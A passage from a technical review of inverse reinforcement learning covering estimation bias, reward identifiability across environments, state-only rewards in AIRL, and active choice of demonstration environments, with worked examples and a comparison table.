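First-stage error can also harm planning when the estimated reward is used in a second environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two approaches to this planning problem. The obvious approach estimates the reward, then treats it as known when planning in the second environment. Errors in the value function estimated from the demonstrations then cause proportional errors in the new Q-function. The alternative solves the Bellman equations of both environments together, so that the planning problem influences how the estimator fits the first environment. Hao and colleagues prove that this cancels the proportional effect. With unlimited data, both approaches give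 the same answer. The joint approach needs demonstrations that cover the states and actions that matter in the second environment, which is demanding when the environments differ a lot.

### Squared errors from single samples

A different bias arises when an estimator searches for a Q-function by minimising the squared error in the Bellman equation. The equation involves the expected value of the next state, but each record contains only one next state. Kang shows what happens to the average squared error:

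$$E\big[(Q-r-\gamma V(s'))^2\big]=\big(Q-r-\gamma E[V(s')]\big)^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s')\big).$$

The first term on the right is the error the analyst wants to minimise. The second is a penalty on randomness. Suppose an action with no immediate reward leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal chance. The variance of the next state's value is 25, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the squared error is $0.81\times 25=20.25$ even when $Q$ has its correct value of 4.5. An action with no immediate reward that always leads to a state worth 5 also has a Q-value of 4.5, but its squared error is zero.

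The penalty matters because the estimator also fits the next-state values and can reduce the penalty by moving them closer together. If those values were fixed, the penalty would be constant. Suppose the analyst knows that the two states give rewards of 0 and 10 and that the episode then ends. The estimator minimises the squared errors for the risky action and for these final moves, counting each final move half as often as the risky action. The fitted values of the two states are then 2.2 and 7.8, even with unlimited data. The analyst would overestimate the reward for any other action that leads straight to the better state by about 2, because the estimate would attribute to that reward the $0.9\times(10-7.8)$ of the action's value that the fitted state value leaves out.

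If the data contained two independent next states for each state and action, the analyst could multiply the two errors instead of squaring one, and the average would be correct. Recorded behaviour almost never provides such pairs. A more practical remedy is to estimate the variance with a second regression, which predicts $V(s')$ from the current state and action, and subtract it. In the example, this regression predicts 5 and its average squared error is 25, so subtracting $0.81\times25$ leaves the correct value of zero.

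The second regression must be updated as $V$ changes during training. If it predicts 4 instead of 5, its average squared error is 26, and the estimator subtracts 0.81 too much. Training could then lower the objective by making the next state's value harder to predict. Training therefore alternates between improving the prediction and improving the Q-function. GLADIUS, a method that Kang presents, takes alternating gradient steps on a corrected objective of this kind.

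GenPQR's regressions avoid the variance penalty in another way, by holding the next-state values fixed while fitting the new $Q$ in each round, which makes the penalty a constant. But repeated regression cannot converge to the true Q-function if the model cannot represent it. It may also fail to converge because the data come from the expert's choices, while the equation uses the reference policy. In one of Kang's examples, one state leads to a second, which leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. The model gives the first state a value of $\theta$ and the second $2\theta$, so $\theta=0$ gives the exact values. But if 99% of the data come from the first state and $\gamma=0.99$, each round of regression multiplies $\theta$ by about 1.94.

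A value function can have a small Bellman error and still be inaccurate. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant $C$ to the true values creates a Bellman error of only $(1-\gamma)C$. With $\gamma=0.99$, values that are 100 too high everywhere have a Bellman error of 1. This particular mistake leaves the policy unchanged and shifts every inferred reward by only 1.

### Penalties that shrink the reward

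Most estimators penalise large rewards, which keeps the estimate finite when the data contain no mistakes. The penalty also shrinks the estimate towards zero, most strongly where the data constrain it least. Suppose an observer watches an expert choose between two actions and maximises the average log-likelihood minus $0.005g^2$, where $g$ is the reward gap. With unlimited data, the observer estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.95, but a true gap of 4.6 as 3.1. The expert's near-certain preference therefore looks about three times as strong as the mild one, rather than 4.6 times. The observer can avoid this bias by weakening the penalty as the number of demonstrations grows.

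Stopping an algorithm early can have a similar effect. GenPQR's regressions start from zero, and each round removes only part of the remaining error. At $\gamma=0.9$, up to 43% of the initial error can remain after eight rounds and up to 66% after four, ignoring a factor for how well the data cover the reference policy. One of the paper's comparisons used neural networks and boosted decision trees, starting from equally accurate policies. The neural networks ran for eight rounds and had a mean squared error of 0.37, while the trees ran for four and had an error of 1.07. The number of rounds may explain part of this difference, though the two kinds of model differ in other ways.

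*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo et al., 2026) reports a case where shrinkage helped. In the simulation, one agent sets the insulation and airflow of an eight-zone building, and a second agent controls the heating and cooling. The first agent does not know the second's reward, so it infers the reward from behaviour and uses it to predict the second's response. The method discards combinations of reward weights that have little effect on behaviour, because dividing by such small effects would produce enormous estimates. The recovered reward was on a scale of 0.2 to 3.2, although the largest true weight was 30.

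The first agent did better with this reward than with the true one. Its average return was about −130, compared with about −154 for the best version that Kusaka and colleagues could build using the true reward. They attribute this to the true reward's very steep gradients, which made optimisation harder and led the search to a poor solution.

### Features that cannot express the reward

An estimator can only return a reward that its features can express, so when a feature is missing, the estimate can fit the demonstrations and still be wrong in other situations. Suppose a heating agent's penalty is the square of the total temperature deviation in two zones, $(s_1+s_2)^2 = s_1^2+s_2^2+2s_1s_2$, but the analyst includes only the two squares as features. If the demonstrations only show one zone at a time being one degree too warm, the analyst infers a weight of 1 on each square and predicts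 a penalty of 2 when both zones are one degree too warm. The true penalty is 4. If both zones always warm up together by the same amount, the analyst can fit the data perfectly with a weight of 2 on each square, but then predicts a penalty of 2 when a single zone is one degree too warm, where the true penalty is 1.

Kusaka and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch in the building task. They added products such as $s_is_j$ to the true reward, but gave the estimator only squares. The first agent's return hardly changed, staying between −128 and −129. With the true reward it was lower, between −171 and −156, again because of the steep gradients. They did not measure the error in the reward, which cannot have been zero. In another test they fixed three of the weights at 1, when the true values were 8, 3 and 8, and the return was still −130. The method had left those weights unestimated because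 behaviour in this building hardly depended on them. The same reward might work less well in a building where behaviour depends on them more.

The GenPQR experiments compared estimated rewards directly with the true reward, in an environment where the true reward depended on both the state and the action. A version of AIRL with a state-only reward estimated a reward that had a correlation of −0.01 with the true one. Its policy was still useful, because when GenPQR used it as the first stage and computed a reward that could depend on actions, the correlation rose to 0.72.

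## Choosing demonstrations and environments so that rewards transfer

Transfer error measures how badly a reward learned in one environment can perform in another. Let $P$ be the dynamics of the new environment, $r$ the true reward, $\hat r$ the recovered one, and $\pi_P(r)$ the soft-optimal policy for $r$ under $P$. If $J_P(\pi,r)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $r$, including the entropy bonus, the transfer error is

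$$J_P(\pi_P(r),\,r)-J_P(\pi_P(\hat r),\,r).$$

A recovered reward's error in an environment is the true return that an agent loses by training on that reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) calls a reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of environments if its error is at most $\varepsilon$ in every one.

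In the bus engine example, the best possible return with the engine that never wears out is 10.5, starting from a new engine. An agent trained on the reward that fixes replacement at zero falls short of this by 0.3, and one trained on the least-squares reward falls short by 2.2.

### What a second environment reveals

Suppose the analyst can also watch the manager run a company whose engines never wear out. With ordinary engines, the manager's log-odds of running a new engine instead of replacing it are 2.1. This figure includes both the difference in immediate reward and the future cost of wear, because running the engine leaves it worn while replacing it leaves a new one. With engines that never wear out, both actions leave a new engine, so the log-odds of 3 are the difference in immediate reward alone. The discounted cost of wear therefore lowers the ordinary log-odds by 0.9, which means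 that having a new engine is worth 1 more than having a worn one. This was the missing number, so the analyst can now calculate all four rewards up to a constant.

Potential shaping generally hides different changes to the reward in different environments, because the shaping term $\Phi(s)-\gamma E[\Phi(s')]$ depends on the dynamics. A change stays hidden in two environments only if it is a shaping term in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if a potential in each environment can produce the same shaped reward. Adding a constant to the reward always stays hidden, since a constant potential produces that change in any environment. Cao and colleagues prove that if no other changes stay hidden in both environments, the behaviour of two soft-optimal agents with the same reward,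 one in each environment, determines that reward up to a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. For environment $i$, let $M_i$ be a matrix with a row for each state-action pair, a column for each state, and entries

$$M_i\big[(s,a),s'\big]=\mathbf 1[s=s']-\gamma_i P_i(s'|s,a).$$

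Multiplying $M_i$ by a potential gives the corresponding shaping term. With $n$ states, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,M_1\;\;M_2\,]=2n-1.$$

The combined matrix has $2n$ columns, but its rank is at most $2n - 1$ because of the constant potentials. For the two engines, the matrix is 4 × 4 and has rank 3, so the condition holds. It also held for all 100 pairs of random environments that Rolland and colleagues generated, with 18 states and five actions in each environment.

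The environments can have the same dynamics if the two experts discount the future differently. Rolland and colleagues found that different discounting was enough in a grid world with 100 cells.

Two environments can also reveal a faulty model, as the two raffles did. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the two policies provide $2n(k-1)$ independent numbers, while the reward has only $nk-1$ unknowns apart from the constant. The remaining $n(k-2)+1$ numbers, or 201 for 100 states and four actions, can be used to check whether a single reward fits both experts.

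### When the environments barely differ

The rank condition either holds or fails, but when the observer has only a limited number of demonstrations, a recovered reward can transfer badly even if the condition holds. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two actions and two states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in the unrewarded state raises the chance of staying there by a small amount $b$. The condition holds for any $b$ above zero, but if the observer recovers the reward with its sign reversed, the experts in both environments still look almost optimal. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.8 in return, on a scale where staying in the rewarded state forever earns 10.

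With $b=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the expert in the second environment picks the better action in the unrewarded state 50.2% of the time, and the reversed reward predicts 49.8%. Telling the true reward from the reversed one with about 98% confidence takes roughly 200,000 choices in that state. About 300 choices with the new engine would be enough to reject the reward that fixes replacement at zero, because its prediction is off by 6 percentage points.

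To measure how different two environments are, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. Here the spaces are the sets of shaping terms in the two environments. The smallest angle is always zero because both sets contain the constants. The second-smallest, $\theta$, shows how close any other hidden change in one environment comes to being hidden in the other. If both experts' behaviour is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the recovered reward, the transfer error in any environment is at most a constant times

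$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}.$$

For small angles, halving $\theta$ makes this bound four times as large.

The constant can be very large because it contains the factor $\exp(2R/((1-\gamma)\beta))$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, this factor alone is nearly 500 million. The bound covers the worst case, and in practice the angle is more useful for comparing pairs of environments. In grid-world tests, one expert acted in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger winds widened the angle and improved transfer to a grid with a south wind.

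The analyst may also have to estimate the dynamics, and a small error can make a matrix that fails the rank condition appear to satisfy it. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the estimated matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed a threshold, which is about 0.025 with four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of at most 0.01 in each transition matrix.

### Rewards that no number of environments can reveal

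Many environments contain a variable the agent cannot influence, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues prove that if such a variable depends only on its own past, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward.

For example, suppose someone adds a bonus $f(z)$ to the reward whenever the wind is in state $z$. The agent cannot affect the wind, so every policy collects the same expected bonus and behaviour does not change. This is true in every environment where the agent cannot affect the wind, even if the wind patterns differ.

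The missing information is therefore harmless in all those environments. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition for transfer to a single target environment. Watching an expert there must reveal nothing about the reward beyond what experts in the existing environments already reveal. In a windy grid world with 400 states, experts in four wind patterns were enough to meet this condition, even though they did not identify the reward. The condition depends only on the dynamics and discount factors, so a designer can check it before collecting demonstrations.

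Knowing the form of the reward can also help determine it when the environments alone are not enough. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With two environments and 400 states, the matrix had a rank of 552 instead of the required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the two environments determined it exactly, including the constant.

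### Allowing rewards only on states

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to recover a transferable reward from one environment by allowing rewards to depend only on the state. If two such rewards have the same soft-optimal policy, they differ by a shaping term. This term cannot depend on the action, so the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action. With deterministic dynamics, all states the agent can reach in one step from a given state must therefore have the same potential. Fu and colleagues call such states linked, and extend the links through chains of states. If these chains connect all states, the potential is constant and the reward is known up to a constant.

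A machine that alternates between loading and unloading, whatever action it takes, fails this condition because no loading state is linked to an unloading state. Adding 1 to the reward in every loading state and subtracting $1/\gamma$ in every unloading state doesn't change its behaviour. But a new version of the machine that could load repeatedly could collect the extra 1 at every step by continuing to load.

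Cao and colleagues object that Fu and colleagues do not state precisely what the condition requires of the actions. If there is only one action and it can lead to any state, all states are linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. The exact requirement is that only constant potentials have the same expected next value under every action. Linking guarantees this for deterministic dynamics, and for random dynamics if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Rolland and colleagues point out that the exact requirement also makes two discount factors sufficient in a single environment.

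*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise reports cases where every state is linked but AIRL cannot recover the reward. It proposes testing instead whether the transition matrix minus the identity matrix has rank $n-1$.

Random dynamics also cause a problem for AIRL itself. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, AIRL's shaping term depends on the single next state that occurred, but the equation it must satisfy contains an average over next states. AIRL's guarantee therefore covers only deterministic dynamics, and it also assumes that training reaches an exact equilibrium.

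Restricting the reward to depend only on state made a large difference in Fu and colleagues' tests. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, while the policy that GAIL had learned with the original body scored −59. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the learned reward was useful but fell well short of the true one. In a maze whose walls moved after training, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal.

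The restriction does harm when the demonstrator cares about the action itself, as in the swapped-destinations example. Cao and colleagues give a test for whether any state-only reward can explain a policy, but a policy can pass even if the true reward depends on the action. The test is also weak when there are only two actions, because it then has $n$ equations for $n$ unknown potentials.

### Choosing the next environment

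Changing the environment can be easier than collecting another demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for example, can alter an object's weight or friction in minutes, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration from a fixed list. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum $\theta\cdot\phi$ of known features.

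For each environment visited, the method computes a loss,

$$V^*_P(\Pi_P\theta)-\theta\cdot\Pi_P\hat\phi,$$

where $V^*_P(\theta)$ is the best achievable return under weights $\theta$, including the entropy bonus, and $\hat\phi$ is the average of the feature totals in the demonstrations. Without $\Pi_P$, this is the min-max IRL loss. The projection $\Pi_P$ removes the directions of $\theta$ that have no effect on behaviour in environment $P$. When the dynamics are random, luck makes $\hat\phi$ vary in those directions too, and without the projection this noise would shift the estimate. The learner adds up the losses from all the environments visited so far and chooses the weights that minimise the total.

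The next step is to measure what each environment can teach. Its information matrix $H_P$ contains the second derivatives of $V^*_P$ with respect to the weights. For a change to the weights in direction $v$, the number $v^\top H_Pv$ shows how strongly the optimal policy responds. It is zero for shaping terms and for rewards in states that the agent cannot reach. After $k$ rounds, the sum of the matrices for the environments visited, $H_{(k)}$, records how much the learner knows in each direction. The information gain of an environment is

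$$g_k(P)=\max_v\frac{v^\top H_P\,v}{v^\top H_{(k)}\,v},$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions that at least one environment on the list can reveal. The gain is high when behaviour in $P$ depends on something the learner knows little about. Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the transfer error in $P$ is at most $g_k(P)$ times a factor that is the same for every environment. The environment with the highest gain therefore has the largest bound on its error, and it is also where another demonstration would teach the learner most.

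The gain depends on the true weights, so the learner first gets a rough estimate of them in a warm-up phase, visiting all the environments in turn. It then computes the gains from its current estimate and always queries the environment with the highest gain.

Suppose nine of ten environments reveal only one direction of the reward, the tenth reveals only a second direction, and each visit adds one unit of information. After 100 visits, a learner that rotates through the environments has 90 units about the first direction and 10 about the second. A learner that always chooses the environment with the largest gain visits the tenth half the time and has 50 units about each direction. Its largest remaining gain is 1/50 instead of 1/10, which makes the bound on the transfer error five times smaller.

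With $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations each, the guaranteed transfer error across the list is of order $1/(nm)$, up to logarithmic factors. This extends the $1/N$ rate for reward weights to demonstrations from several environments. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for directions that matter there but no listed environment reveals. Only a better list can reduce this bias, however many demonstrations are collected.

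### How much the choice helps

Villin and colleagues compared methods on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten training environments. The table gives the worst transfer error over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "uniform" sets, all the environments differed strongly from one another. In the "mixed" sets, some pairs were much more alike than others.

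| Method | Uniform | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| All environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the uniform sets, almost all the benefit came from using several environments, and choosing among them added little. Choosing helped more in the mixed sets, where it cut the error by about a third compared with rotation. In both kinds of set, IRL from a single environment did worse than copying the expert's policy, contrary to the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies.

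The largest saving was in a set of 100 random mazes, where active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 demonstrations taken in rotation. The theorem does not cover this version. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The theorem requires a far longer warm-up than any used in the experiments. For ten features of length at most 1, ten-step episodes with deterministic dynamics, and $\beta=1$, the formulas give a warm-up of more than two million demonstrations at 95% confidence. Villin and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is conservative, and in the experiments they set the warm-up to a third of the budget. The results support the selection rule, but a laboratory cannot use the theorem to decide how many demonstrations to collect.

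The method also requires the learner to know the temperature and be able to find the best policy in every environment on the list. If the expert is only approximately soft-optimal, an extra error remains. The experiments used small, fully known environments and simulated experts who followed the assumed model exactly.

In the maze tests, the method often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. A soft-optimal expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the ordinary cells have the same reward. But a person might search systematically for a way through and then give up, and the method would wrongly infer from both behaviors that the person prefers particular cells.

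### Other ways to reduce transfer error

A 2024 method by Buening and colleagues, who include two members of Villin's group, also chooses environments. Villin and colleagues describe it as looking for environments where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. It has no guarantee on the number of demonstrations needed, and the number of reinforcement learning problems it must solve in round $k$ grows as $k$ times the number of environments. Villin and colleagues' method instead reuses policies that the reward estimation has already computed.

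Lindner and colleagues (2022) proposed active exploration, which keeps the environment's dynamics fixed and uses the set of still-plausible rewards to choose what to explore. This can save samples, but it cannot remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, because no state in that environment contains the information needed to resolve it.

Hao and colleagues' coupled approach addresses estimation error rather than ambiguity. It needs expert demonstrations only in the first environment. In the second, it uses recorded transitions, which can come from any policy that covers the relevant states and actions. It relies on the same kind of normalisation as GenPQR, so it still recovers the wrong reward if that normalisation is false.

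Let $Q_1$ be the function from which the analyst computes the reward, as in GenPQR, and $Q_2$ the soft Q-function in the new environment. Each has to satisfy its own Bellman equation, and the second equation contains the reward computed from $Q_1$. Let $b_1(Q_1)$ and $b_2(Q_1,Q_2)$ be the amounts by which the two equations fail. The coupled approach solves

$$\min_{Q_1,Q_2}\ \max_{l_1,l_2}\ \frac c2\|Q_1\|^2+\frac12\|Q_2\|^2+\langle l_1,b_1(Q_1)\rangle+\langle l_2,b_2(Q_1,Q_2)\rangle,$$

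where $l_1$ and $l_2$ are functions that weight the failures at each state and action, and $c$ sets the strength of a penalty. A small error in $Q_1$ changes the last term in proportion to its size. In the coupled solution, $l_1$ takes the value at which the opposite change in the third term cancels this effect. Only terms that depend on the square of the error remain. If the analyst estimates $Q_1$ first and then freezes it, $l_1$ takes no account of the second environment and the proportional effect survives.

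Some errors do not cancel. Under both approaches, having too few recorded transitions in either environment still causes proportional errors. The coupled approach's error bound also loosens when the demonstrations rarely cover states that the new policy visits often. If a state takes up 10% of the new policy's time but only 0.1% of the demonstrations, the bound includes the ratio of the two, which is 100. Hao and colleagues report that results from a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory. The approach could complement active selection, since demonstrations from well-chosen environments leave less ambiguity to be resolved by normalisation.

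### When the demonstrator cannot be moved

Moving a demonstrator to a new environment helps only if the person understands it and the reward stays the same. A driver who moves from dry roads to icy ones may drive badly for weeks and give poor demonstrations during that time. The driver may also care more about safety on ice, and then the reward differs between the two environments unless the states describe the road surface. Researchers can let a laboratory operator practise before each recording, but they cannot ask a doctor to treat patients whose bodies respond differently to drugs.

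Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single expert whose environment changes naturally over time, as often happens in economics, provided the expert adapts and the reward stays the same. Firms that borrow at different interest rates may likewise provide the needed variation in discount factors, if they are otherwise alike.

A deadline can also substitute for a second environment. Suppose the agent has a fixed number of steps, the reward for each action stays the same over time, and the observer knows the value of each final state. On the last step, the observer already knows the value of what follows, so they can infer from the agent's choices how the immediate rewards of the actions in each state compare. From choices on earlier steps, they can also infer which next states are better. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent in one such environment can determine the reward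 up to a constant. The agent must be able to reach every state at a common time, and different sequences of actions must lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits. The observer also has to record many episodes, because the policy changes at every step.

If none of this is available, the observer has to restrict the reward in advance or, as Lazzati and Metelli do, choose a policy that performs reasonably across all the rewards that fit. A reward from one environment can still transfer to very similar ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the resulting error by a term for the expert's apparent suboptimality or a term proportional to $\sin^2\theta_{\max}$, whichever is larger, where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the two environments. They also show that

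$$\sin\theta_{\max}\ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac nk}\;\|P-P'\|,$$

where $\|P-P'\|$ is the spectral norm of the difference between the two sets of transition probabilities. For 100 states, four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the multiplier is 45. The inequality therefore says nothing once that norm exceeds about 0.02, although the angle itself, which a computer can calculate directly, may still be small.
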